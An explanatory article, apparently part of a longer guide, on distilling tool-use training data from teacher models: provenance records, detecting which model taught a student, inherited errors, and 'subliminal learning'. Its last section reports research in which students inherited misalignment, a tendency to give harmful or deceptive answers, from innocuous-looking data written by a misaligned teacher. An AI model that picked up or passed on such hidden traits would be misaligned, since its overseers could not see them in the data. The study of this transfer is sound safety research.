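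Anthropic objects that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them. The price per token has to cover the cost of running the model, but it recovers development costs only gradually, over many customers. On the estimate above, Anthropic would receive about $65,000 for 100,000 Fable attempts, a tiny part of what a frontier model costs to build.

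Lambert's argument works best for routine jobs that many models can do, such as cleaning up text. The customer is mostly paying for processing and could easily switch to a cheaper model. Anthropic's objection is stronger when a builder wants an ability that only Anthropic's model has, because the builder gains from research that the token price barely covers. Open-weight models have the same gap between price and development cost, but their developers chose to let other companies run them, often without charging them.

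## Finding out which model taught a dataset or a student

The simplest way to learn which models wrote a dataset is to read its documentation, provided the builder kept good records. If the records are missing, an investigator can look for traces of the teacher model in the data or in a student trained on it. Methods for finding these traces have improved a lot since 2025, but they work better on prose than on tool calls, and they are better at showing that two models are related than how they are related.

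### What a dataset card should contain

Open datasets usually come with a card, a page that describes the contents and gives the licence. For model-written data, a useful card has one entry for each of the five jobs, from writing tasks to judging. In an invented dataset for the order assistant, the entry for the trajectories could look like this:

```json
{"job": "producing trajectories",
 "model": "GLM-4.7, 8-bit weights",
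 "access": "own machines",
 "dates": "2026-11-02 to 2026-11-09",
 "settings": {"temperature": 0.8, "max_turns": 30},
 "terms": "MIT licence",
 "filter": "final database state matches the reference",
 "kept": "8,140 of 12,000 attempts"}
```

The dates matter most for closed models, because a provider can change the model behind a name. A merged dataset also needs a label on every record, because users can't filter by teacher if the card only lists all the teachers together. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took data from an NVIDIA collection for its open model Olmo 3, but kept only the reasoning samples that came from DeepSeek and Qwen models and involved no Llama model.

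Many cards fall well short of this. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites left out the licence in more than 70% of cases. Details of the teacher are unlikely to be more complete, since a licence takes only one line to state.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for the summary covers whether the company used synthetic data and, if so, which models on the market generated it. Someone who publishes only a dataset doesn't have to fill it in.

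Even good records can be hard to follow, because they are spread over many documents. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, first tried to trace one model's sources by hand, but after many hours the result was still far from complete. They then built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that collects a model's official papers, cards and code, identifies the other models and datasets they mention, and repeats the process for each of those. For four well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 links that passed a separate check, in chains of up to eight steps, while the best general-purpose model they tried found 314. Another language model did the checking, so some of the links may be wrong.

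One of the chains involves the tool-use data used to train DR Tulu, a research agent from Ai2. According to the paper's main text, OpenAI's models generated this data. But the appendix adds trajectories from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by default. So Claude probably wrote some of the data, unless someone changed the default. Most of ModSleuth's evidence appeared in only one kind of source, so a reader who checked only the card would have missed much of it.

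ModSleuth can find only what developers have disclosed. Adhikesaven and colleagues warn that a model may seem to have few dependencies just because its developer published little. This puts open projects at a disadvantage, since the projects that keep the most careful records will show the longest lists of teachers.

### Students that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

The best-known sign of distillation is a model that gives the wrong name when asked what it is. Lambert attributes this to next-token training. A student learns phrases that are common in the teacher's text, and "I'm Claude" can be one of them.

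Models often misidentify themselves. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. But some cases are hard to explain by distillation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a Google Gemini model that claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and a GPT-4 that called itself GPT-3. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but OpenAI's o4-mini once said it was Claude Instant. The web contains many chatbot conversations, so a model can pick up another model's name even if nobody deliberately trained it on that model's outputs.

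A model that correctly names its developer may still have been trained on another model's output. Microsoft built Phi-4 largely on data from GPT models, yet it did not have the highest score on the identity test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), which suggests that its developers had curated the data about its identity. A developer can delete every record that contains the word "Claude" with one line of code, and the student will still learn from the rest. If a model gives the wrong name, that is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove which model taught it.

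### Recognising a model by its style

Frontier models have become good at recognising each other's prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They gave each text to five other models, or in some cases to the one that wrote it, and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

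| Model that guessed | Right company, all texts | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight companies | Right exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

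The near-perfect scores for the three largest American companies make the method look more reliable than it is. A detector that defaults to "Claude" in unclear cases will correctly label every Claude text, but it will also attribute many other models' texts to Claude. The detectors probably did this for most of the texts from open-weight models that they attributed to Claude, since they cited few of the features that distinguish Claude's writing.

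The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Two results suggest that this was more than a default guess. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, to Moonshot, so it can recognise Moonshot's style. The detectors also identified specific features of Claude's prose in K3 and GLM-5.3, such as its dry wit, and found them much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same change.

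This fits Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot and Zhipu, but a similar style doesn't show how it arose. A model could write like Claude because its developer trained it on Claude's text, used Claude as a judge, or trained it on public data that contains a lot of Claude's writing.

Style detection is much more reliable for checking whether a person wrote a text, which is useful when a card says that human annotators wrote the tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, also recognised 97% and flagged none of the human-written documents. Errors may be more common on recent text, since Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram classified as human-written.

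None of these tests included tool calls. A tool call such as `{"order_id": "4417"}` involves almost none of the small writing choices that a news article does, so a style detector applied to a trajectory relies mostly on the reasoning and the final answer.

### Inferring the teacher from the student

If the training data are secret, the student may be the only thing left to examine. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) tested students that were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each taught by one of five open-weight models. Simply comparing the student's text with each teacher's was hardly better than guessing. A better method replaced words with their parts of speech, so that "the late parcel arrived" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb, and trained a classifier on the most common four-word patterns. The classifier picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of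 the time, depending on the task, against 20% by chance.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect outputs from each candidate teacher and measure how much easier those outputs became for the student to predict. The score for teacher $k$ is

$$f_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_R(y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(y_i^{(k)})\right],$$

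where $y_i^{(k)}$ is the teacher's answer to question $i$, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token under the earlier model and the student. Suppose teacher A's text has a loss of 1.2 under the earlier model and 0.9 under the student, while teacher B's goes from 0.8 to 0.7. The student finds B's text easier, but it has improved more on A's (by 0.3 against 0.1), so A is the likelier teacher.

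The researchers trained 19 students, mostly on about 1,000 examples each, and the method picked the right teacher out of four for every student. Without the earlier model, the same measure was right for only two of the 19. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, from among ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models that other groups had trained. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

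One candidate always ranks first, however, even if none of them taught the student. To decide whether distillation had happened, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to lead the second by a minimum margin. They tested every student once with its real teacher among the candidates and once without.

| How they set the minimum margin | Real teacher identified | Another model wrongly identified when the real teacher was absent |
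|---|---|---|
| On other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| On students of different teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| On other public students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The second row is closest to a real investigation of an unfamiliar teacher, and there the method gave a false positive about a quarter of the time. The first row shows no errors in 19 tests, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. All the students the method missed in the controlled tests had learned from Llama 3.3, which doesn't produce a long reasoning trace.

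The method needed reasoning traces to identify DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher, and failed for all seven of its students when it compared them with only R1's final answers. This is a serious problem for investigating closed teachers, because their providers mostly hide the reasoning. The method also needs an earlier version of the student that the teacher hasn't influenced. The tests covered only students with a single teacher in their last stage of training, which excludes those trained on merged datasets like UniToolCall.

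### Watermarks that reach the student

A provider can make detection easier by putting a hidden statistical pattern in its model's text. One common design, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on, uses a secret key to replace the random numbers with which a model picks its next token. The key and the preceding tokens give every possible token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token a probability of $p_v$, it writes the token with the highest value of

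$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Suppose the order assistant has written that the parcel should, and the next word could be "arrive", with a probability of 0.6, or "come", with 0.3. If the key gives "arrive" 0.5 and "come" 0.9, the values are 0.32 and 0.70, and the model writes "come". Averaged over many keys, each word still appears as often as the model's probabilities say it should. Someone who has the key can calculate the numbers again and add up the score

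$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the number for the token that actually appears at position $t$. Text without the watermark averages 1 per token. A reply of 400 tokens would then score about 400, and only one unmarked reply in a thousand would score above 465. The investigator can choose the false-positive rate in advance, which none of the other methods allows.

A student trained on watermarked text tends to pick up part of the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a test in which 10% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. With access to the student's weights, the investigators found a signal so strong that the probability of getting it by chance was below one in ten billion. They could still detect the watermark at the same 10% share when they could only query the student, though less clearly.

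A judge model can also leave a mark on a student. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hid a mark in a model's numerical scores, and a student trained only on those scores acquired it. The mark was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it. This method could eventually identify a closed model that only graded trajectories, if its owner had marked the scores.

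Companies are starting to watermark the output of commercial models because European law requires them to mark AI-generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark their text from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and that Anthropic plans to offer a detection service. The mark doesn't identify the customer, so it couldn't show whose account produced a dataset.

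The main weakness of watermarking for tool-use data is that it depends on words the model could have chosen differently. Anthropic says code usually has less of the mark than other text, and a tool call with an exact order number has hardly any room for it. Most of the signal would have to come from explanations and replies to the customer. Older datasets won't have Claude's mark, and a detector for one company's watermark can't show whether another company's model wrote the text.

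### When one model rewrites another's work

Rewriting training data can hide the original teacher while keeping most of its decisions. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes training trajectories for an agent that uses 18 visual tools to read maps and inspect images. OpenAI's GPT-5 explored each task and produced the tool calls, and the researchers kept only trajectories that reached the right answer. An open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then rewrote the thoughts between the calls to make the reasoning more varied, leaving the calls, the tools' replies and the answers unchanged.

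In the notation from the first section, a finished record is

$$\tau = (q, \; r_1^{\text{Qwen}}, a_1^{\text{GPT-5}}, o_1, \; r_2^{\text{Qwen}}, y^{\text{GPT-5}}).$$

The student learns its reasoning style from Qwen and its tool choices from GPT-5. A style detector would mostly detect Qwen's writing, since the thoughts contain most of the free text. If GPT-5's thoughts had contained a watermark, a complete rewrite would have removed it. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the first model, the second or neither in such a case.

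If Claude polishes trajectories that GLM wrote, a detector may find Claude's watermark throughout. Anthropic says the mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it, so an investigator might conclude that Claude had solved the tasks when it had only improved the wording.

The order and choice of tool calls might be a better clue to the teacher after a dataset has been rewritten. Terminal-Lego compared four teachers and found that their students ranked in the same order as they did on the habit of inspecting files before changing them. But none of these studies tried to identify an unknown teacher from its tool use. For now, the only dependable evidence about a rewritten dataset is a record of which two models were used and what each did, like the one Li and colleagues published.

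### Chains of teachers

An open-weight teacher may itself have learned from a closed model. The American company Thinking Machines used open-weight teachers for Inkling, which it released in July 2026. It says it pretrained the model itself, then began the next stage with SFT on synthetic data from models "including Kimi K2.5". The company says the SFT took a small fraction of the computing power and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts.

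The formal documentation does not disclose this. Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation* says that the company generates and uses synthetic data, but does not name a teacher. NVIDIA's card for Inkling lists the amount of training data and the labelling method as "Undisclosed". Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation. Even the launch announcement leaves out the other teachers, how much data each one wrote and what kind of tasks the data covered.

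Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, so Claude could be an indirect source for Inkling. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a general pattern in which Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from American closed models and release open-weight models, which Western companies then lawfully use in training.

It is unknown how much of Claude's behaviour Inkling would inherit this way. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed nearly all of Kimi K2.5's texts to Moonshot, so K2.5 doesn't seem to write much like Claude, at least to that detector. But Claude could still have influenced how K2.5 uses tools, and Inkling's long reinforcement learning could have changed whatever it inherited from K2.5.

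Tracing models further back doesn't always lead to a clear origin. When Rawat and colleagues tested models with unknown teachers, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ both ranked near the top. They also tested GPT-OSS, one of Toucan's teachers, but it has no suitable earlier version for comparison. They describe all these results as preliminary, and the models may well have influenced each other in more than one direction.

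Data from an open-weight teacher may be better because of a closed model, even though producing more data no longer requires that model. If Moonshot used Claude's outputs to train K2.5, K2.5's trajectories might have been worse without Claude, and using K2.5 as the teacher instead of Claude doesn't change that. But anyone with K2.5's weights can produce new trajectories without asking Anthropic, even if Anthropic withdraws Claude, and none of the new text comes from Claude.

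A builder can therefore honestly say that no closed model was used to make a dataset, but usually can't say that no closed model influenced it. The builder should put only the first claim on the dataset card, along with the exact version of each teacher and a link to its documentation. If that documentation doesn't list the teacher's sources, the builder should note this on the card, because readers may otherwise assume the teacher had none.

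## Errors the student takes over from its teacher

A student learns its teacher's mistakes along with its skills, because SFT trains it to reproduce every unmasked token, whether or not the token is correct. Audits have found faults in a large share of open tool-use data. Students can still learn a great deal from flawed records, and under some conditions they outperform their teachers.

Mistakes get into the data in five main ways. The table gives an invented case of each for the order assistant.

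| How the mistake gets in | Case | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier misses a wrong call | A customer with two open orders asks to cancel the newer one. The teacher cancels the older one, and the call runs without error. | Compare the final database with a reference |
| An imitated tool invents a reply | The teacher looks up order 4147 instead of 4417. Order 4147 doesn't exist, but the model playing the tool supplies a delivery date anyway. | Run the call on the real database |
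| The task has no solution | A customer wants a new delivery address, but the tools can only look up orders. The teacher reports that it has changed the address. | Solve the task with the listed tools before giving it to the teacher |
| The teacher uses hidden information | A customer gives only a name. The teacher cancels order 4417 because its private notes contain the number. | Search the earlier messages for every identifier in the call |
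| The judge shares the teacher's blind spot | A British customer asks for delivery on 3/4, meaning 3 April. The teacher books 4 March, and a judge from the same model family agrees. | Have a person or a fixed rule read the date first |

### What the audits found

*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known audit, used ChatGPT to check two of the 2023 datasets against six criteria, covering about 125,000 ToolBench records and 4,200 ToolAlpaca records.

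| Fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| The request lacks a necessary detail | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| The request combines unrelated things | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| The tools can't fulfil the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| An argument value is wrong, missing or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| The calls leave part of the request undone | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Some calls are unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| At least one of these | 84.0% | 44.8% |

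In one record, a user asks for the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the call looks up San Francisco. In another, the user gives the name of a blog but the call leaves the name empty.

When checked against human labels on 50 records from each dataset, ChatGPT identified 95% of the faulty ToolBench records, and 89% of the records it flagged were faulty. For ToolAlpaca, the figures were 90% and 74%. Correcting for missed faults and false alarms gives fault rates of about 79% for ToolBench and 37% for ToolAlpaca, though the correction relies on only 50 records per dataset.

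Newer datasets may still have these problems. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026) checked 100 records each from ToolACE and APIGen by hand, using four of the six criteria. ToolACE records passed 90% of the checks on average, and APIGen records passed 80%. On the same four criteria, the older audit's figures work out to 73% for ToolBench and 83% for ToolAlpaca. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that APIGen's records are more accurate than ToolAlpaca's, even though APIGen's builders ran every call.

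A pass rate of 80% on each check can also leave more than 20% of records with a fault. In APIGen, 20% of records would have a fault if the same records failed all four checks, and 81% would if no record failed more than one.

Manual checks of other recent datasets found similar problems. *When2Call* (2025), a dataset about when not to call a tool, rated 82% of 100 synthetic questions and 94% of 150 synthetic answers as good. *X-Coder* (2026), which covers competitive programming, not tool use, found that 90.0% of 150 synthetic tasks were well defined and 87.3% had a correct solution.

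The remaining errors tend to be hard to see. *ToolRM* (2025), which trains models to judge tool calls, counts 650 wrong argument values and 403 wrong function names in its test set. It describes most of the errors there as subtle, and many of them would pass a format check.

### Steps the student couldn't have justified

Even a successful trajectory can contain a step that made sense only to the teacher. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory2Gym*, argue that a step should be a training target only if the conversation so far supports it. They derive a lower limit for the student's average loss:

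$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(a \mid c)] \;\geq\; H(a \mid c, z) + I(a; z \mid c).$$

Here $c$ is the conversation the student can see, $z$ is what only the teacher knew, and $a$ is the teacher's action. The term $H$ is the uncertainty about $a$ that remains when both $c$ and $z$ are known, and $I$ is how much $z$ reveals about $a$ beyond what $c$ reveals.

In the hidden-information case from the table, the teacher's notes specify exactly what to do, so $H$ is zero. If all 10,000 four-digit order numbers are equally likely, $I$ is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, and training cannot bring the average loss on the number below that. But the student can lower the rest of its loss by learning to write a cancellation followed by some four-digit number. Training therefore rewards it for cancelling a random order when it should have asked which one to cancel.

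Hu and colleagues mask a tool call during training unless it ran successfully and its identifiers appeared earlier in a message or a tool reply. The whole trajectory must also reach the right outcome, with any required steps in the right order. In one of their training records, a lookup by email fails, so the agent asks for the customer's name and postcode and uses them to find the account. The failed lookup stays in the context because it explains the next step, but the student isn't trained to write it.

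A test of the rule on Qwen3-8B kept the interactions the same and changed only which steps counted as targets. The average over three benchmarks rose from 65.2 to 68.0. Each version was trained only once, and one airline task can move the average by 0.56 points, so the gain is suggestive at best.

The rule also misses cases where an identifier is visible but the conversation doesn't show that it is the right one. For example, an earlier lookup might list four open orders, while the one the customer wants to cancel is given only in the teacher's notes. The teacher's call to cancel that order passes because the order number is in the conversation and the final database is correct. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't prove that the visible history determines every action.

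Pipelines that show the teacher the answer, as Magnet did with hints and Su and colleagues did with patches, are especially prone to this problem. Their builders therefore have more reason to check what the student could have known at each step.

### Invented replies and impossible tasks

Masking tool replies stops the student from learning to write them, but the student still learns how the teacher responded to them. If a simulated database finds every order, including ones that don't exist, the student gets no training in handling "order not found".

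In *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) simulate all their tools because many companies can't give a model access to real systems. GPT-OSS-120B writes the calls first, then a matching request. A model given only the request and the tools then predicts the calls again. The record is kept only if the prediction includes the calls at the end of each chain, such as booking a cinema ticket, though it may reach them by a different route. This check catches requests that don't lead to the recorded calls, but it can't catch false replies because the model invents the replies afterwards.

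Imitated error messages in the training data could also teach the student a bad habit. To produce them, a model compares a wrong tool call with the correct one and writes a hint about the difference, which becomes the tool's error message. In one example, an agent logs an intake of 0 calories, and the tool returns a message that the count should reflect actual intake. A real calorie tracker would probably accept the zero. A student trained on many such messages may learn to rely on software to point out its mistakes.

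Impossible tasks are easier to catch when a program can run a solution, as in Terminal-Lego. Yang and colleagues first had a separate model review the tests for common defects, such as values that contradict the task or requirements that the task never mentions. A successful run shows that a solution exists, but the instructions may still lack the information needed to find it. For example, the solution and the tests could both assume a file name that the instructions leave out.

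A task with no solution can still make a useful training record if the teacher recognises the problem. Crouse and colleagues deliberately create requests with missing details. For example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car, and the assistant asks for the deposit and loan length before calling the tool. In *When2Call*, the model sometimes made the opposite mistake and wrote a supposedly unanswerable question that the tool could answer.

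### Judges with the same blind spots

ChatGPT wrote most of ToolBench. When Iskander and colleagues used it to judge that data, the share of errors it caught depended heavily on how they phrased the question. When they asked it directly whether a request contained all the necessary details, it caught 36% of the incomplete ones. When they had it list the required details and extract each from the request, it caught 84%. The same change raised its detection of wrong argument values from 71% to 92%. Having a judge extract the details is therefore an easy way to catch more errors without changing the model.

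Agreement among models does not guarantee that an answer is correct. *X-Coder* used a vote to decide the correct output for each test, and the result was wrong for 12.7% of the audited tasks. Of these errors, 94% came from one kind of task whose tests had empty expected outputs. The researchers added a simple program to detect that pattern.

*LoopTool* (2025) uses the student to find mistakes in the data. Whenever the student's call differs from the recorded one, Qwen3-32B judges whether the student, the record, both or neither is wrong, and a better call from the student can replace a bad record. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but it misses any mistake the student has already learned, because the student's call then matches the record and Qwen3-32B doesn't check it.

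### Confidence without knowledge

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that open models trained on a proprietary model's outputs picked up its style and became better at following instructions, but improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations' outputs from the original's.

The SFT loss helps explain why, because it rewards copying the teacher whether or not the student has the knowledge that the teacher's output relies on. In an example from Greenstein and colleagues, training data about share prices mostly mention well-known companies, so a student learns to turn "Apple" into the ticker symbol AAPL and call the tool straight away. They suspect that a model can do this for popular companies but fails for obscure ones unless it has a way to look the symbol up. The student's call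 for an obscure company would look just as confident, because the training data contained no examples of uncertainty.

Tool use can avoid this problem, because a student that has learned to look up a symbol doesn't need to have memorized it. A builder can provide a lookup tool and keep the trajectories in which the teacher used it, including those where the teacher could have answered without it.

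Later results have overturned the pessimistic view of problem solving, at least for specific kinds of task. Hu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B from 25.0% to 74.2% on Tau2-Bench's help-desk tests with supervised training alone. The command-line and mathematics studies in earlier sections also found large gains from imitation. Compared with the 2023 models, these students started from much stronger base models and trained on data that contained worked steps and tool replies as well as final answers. No experiment here separates the effects of these two differences, but the 2023 study suggested that a better base model mattered more than more imitation data.

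The finding on facts has held up better, except that training can add facts that the data state, though it can't pass on everything else the teacher knows. *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model whose original training text all dated from before 1931, and had other models write training examples from articles about later people and events. With examples from the best of these writer models, the trained model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the later period rose from 39.1% to an average of 60.6%, using at most 10,000 examples per training run. It lost none of its accuracy on older facts.

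### Calling tools that don't exist or don't fit

A program can easily remove calls to invented tools from a dataset by comparing each name with the list of available tools. Iskander and colleagues found no invalid function or parameter names in the ChatGPT-written data they checked. Students can still produce such calls. In one test reported by Hu and colleagues, a customer needed help with slow mobile data, and only the customer could run the diagnostic tools on the phone. The agent, MUA-RL-8B, tried to run them itself ten times, got an error each time and never asked the customer for help. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, so imitation isn't the only source of this behaviour.

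Deciding whether to call a tool at all is harder to measure. Greenstein and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,800 records at a time and tested it on requests where it should not call a tool.

| Training data | BFCL | APIGen | ToolACE | Greenstein and colleagues' own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | — | — | — |
| ToolACE | 95.4% | 28.5% | — | 40.5% |
| APIGen | 97.5% | — | 56.3% | 69.4% |

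On BFCL, training seems to solve the problem almost completely, but the same students did far worse on requests from other datasets. Differences between the tests explain part of this gap. Some requests in the last column suit a tool but lack a required detail, and a model graded everything except BFCL. A builder should therefore not rely on the BFCL score alone. The training data should also include cases where the right response is a question or a refusal, as Toucan's builders learned when their student began calling unsuitable tools.

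Students can also become too cautious. Hu and colleagues' training lowered four of their five students' scores on BFCL's simple user-written requests by 6 to 13 points. They suspect that the students had learned to gather information when one immediate call would have been enough.

A habit can also be right in the training data and wrong elsewhere. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 94% of BFCL's parallel-call questions, the ones that require several calls at once. Simia, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on help-desk trajectories, answered none of 100 correctly. The most likely reason is that it had learned to make one call at a time, although Hu and colleagues didn't test this and used a different prompt format for each model. An audit of individual records would have found no mistake in such data.

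### How much correctness matters

To measure the effect of errors, Yuan and colleagues took about 40,000 examples based on APIGen's data and deliberately corrupted 42% of them, for instance by deleting an argument, swapping the function or pairing the calls with a different request. They then trained a small student, Qwen2-1.5B, on 16,000 examples.

| Training data | Test from the same source | BFCL |
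|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the corrupted data | 70.5% | 55.2% |
| Corrupted data after cleaning by one of seven models | 80.8% to 82.0% | 57.3% to 59.4% |
| Uncorrupted data | 81.7% | 60.2% |

The student lost only 11 points on the first test and 5 on BFCL, although more than 40% of the records in the pool were wrong. Cleaning appears to undo the damage on the first test, but the cleaning models were shown their scores on that test and could try again, usually about ten times. BFCL is the fairer measure because they never saw it, and cleaning recovered between 41% and 84% of the loss there. The uncorrupted data also contain errors, given what Greenstein and colleagues found in APIGen.

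Random errors like these probably do less harm than a real teacher's mistakes. If 58% of the records use the right order number and the rest use various wrong ones, the right number is still the student's most likely choice. But if the teacher always misreads 3/4 as 4 March, the student learns that reading as a rule.

Iskander and colleagues tested the effect of real errors by training LLaMA-7B on different parts of ToolBench. The model completed 35% of the test tasks after training on 10,000 random records, 45% after training on the original 73,000, and 52% after training on 10,000 that met all six criteria. The researchers had cleaned up the test requests by similar standards, which may have favoured the filtered set. On ToolAlpaca, which had fewer faults and only 100 test tasks, filtering made no clear difference.

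Yang and colleagues' 32B student learned well from 2,500 failed trajectories, which seems to conflict with these results. However, a failed command-line trajectory can contain many sensible steps before the one that ruins it, whereas the wrong call in a single-call record is almost everything the student learns to write. Correctness therefore matters most for short records, and long ones need a check on each step as well as on the outcome.

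### Can the student surpass the teacher?

Yang and colleagues' students performed far worse than their teachers. In the comparison of four teachers, even the best student solved only about half as many command-line tasks as its teacher. Students compare better with their teachers on tool calls. Magnet's student beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Toucan's 32B student did slightly better on BFCL's multi-turn problems than Qwen3-32B, one of its three teachers.

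A student can also beat much larger models on the kind of task it was trained for. Hu and colleagues' 4B student scored 69.2% on Tau2-Bench, while a 30B model from the same family, with no special training in the test's shop, airline and telecoms tasks, scored 28.3%.

Filtering explains how a student can improve on its source. Suppose the teacher is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted records that are wrong is then

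$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of its mistakes ($f = 0.1$), only about 6% of the accepted records are wrong. A student that imitated them perfectly would be right 94% of the time on similar tasks. Real students imitate imperfectly, and they get no examples of the tasks that the teacher never solves, because the filter removes them. The gain also depends on the verifier catching mistakes that the teacher can't detect. If the verifier misses all of them too, $f$ is 1 and 40% of the accepted records are wrong, the same share as before filtering.

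## Hidden traits the student takes over from its teacher

A student can pick up habits from its teacher even when no record in the dataset shows them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In experiments, students have picked up preferences, unsafe behaviour and skills this way, mostly when they shared a base model with the teacher. Ordinary teachers can also pass unwanted traits to students from other model families. Deleting the suspicious records usually does little to prevent this, but replacing the teacher's answers in those records can work much better.

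### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before every request) saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of numbers. The researchers remove any output that hints at owls and train a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. A control student trains on lists that the model wrote without the owl prompt.

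In the original experiment, the owl-preferring teacher's student came to prefer owls too, although it had trained only on numbers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that students also inherited a more worrying trait, misalignment (a tendency to give harmful or deceptive answers), from numbers, code or reasoning that a misaligned teacher had written. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues cautioned that favourite animals are simple traits and that it was unclear how the data carried them.

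### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs can't increase the student's loss on the task the teacher trained on. This holds whatever data the student trains on.

A simplified derivation shows why. Suppose the teacher has taken one small training step $\Delta_T$ from the shared weights, in the direction that lowers its loss fastest. For a given input, let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs have then moved by about $J\Delta_T$. The student, still at the old weights, takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

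$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's and teacher's steps never point in opposing directions. For example, a model might have only two weights, and learning to like owls might move the teacher's weights by (1, 2). If the output on some unrelated input is the sum of the weights, the teacher's output is then 3 higher than the student's. With $\eta = 0.1$, the student moves by (0.3, 0.3) to narrow the gap. The dot product of the two steps is 0.9, which is positive, so the student has moved a little towards liking owls even though the input was unrelated to them.

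The theorem doesn't give the size of the change, only its direction. It also covers just one small step of matching outputs, while training on sampled text takes thousands of steps. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons besides $\Delta_T$, and the argument fails.

In practice, transfer also mostly fails between different base models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of three open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the student preferred owls.

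| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
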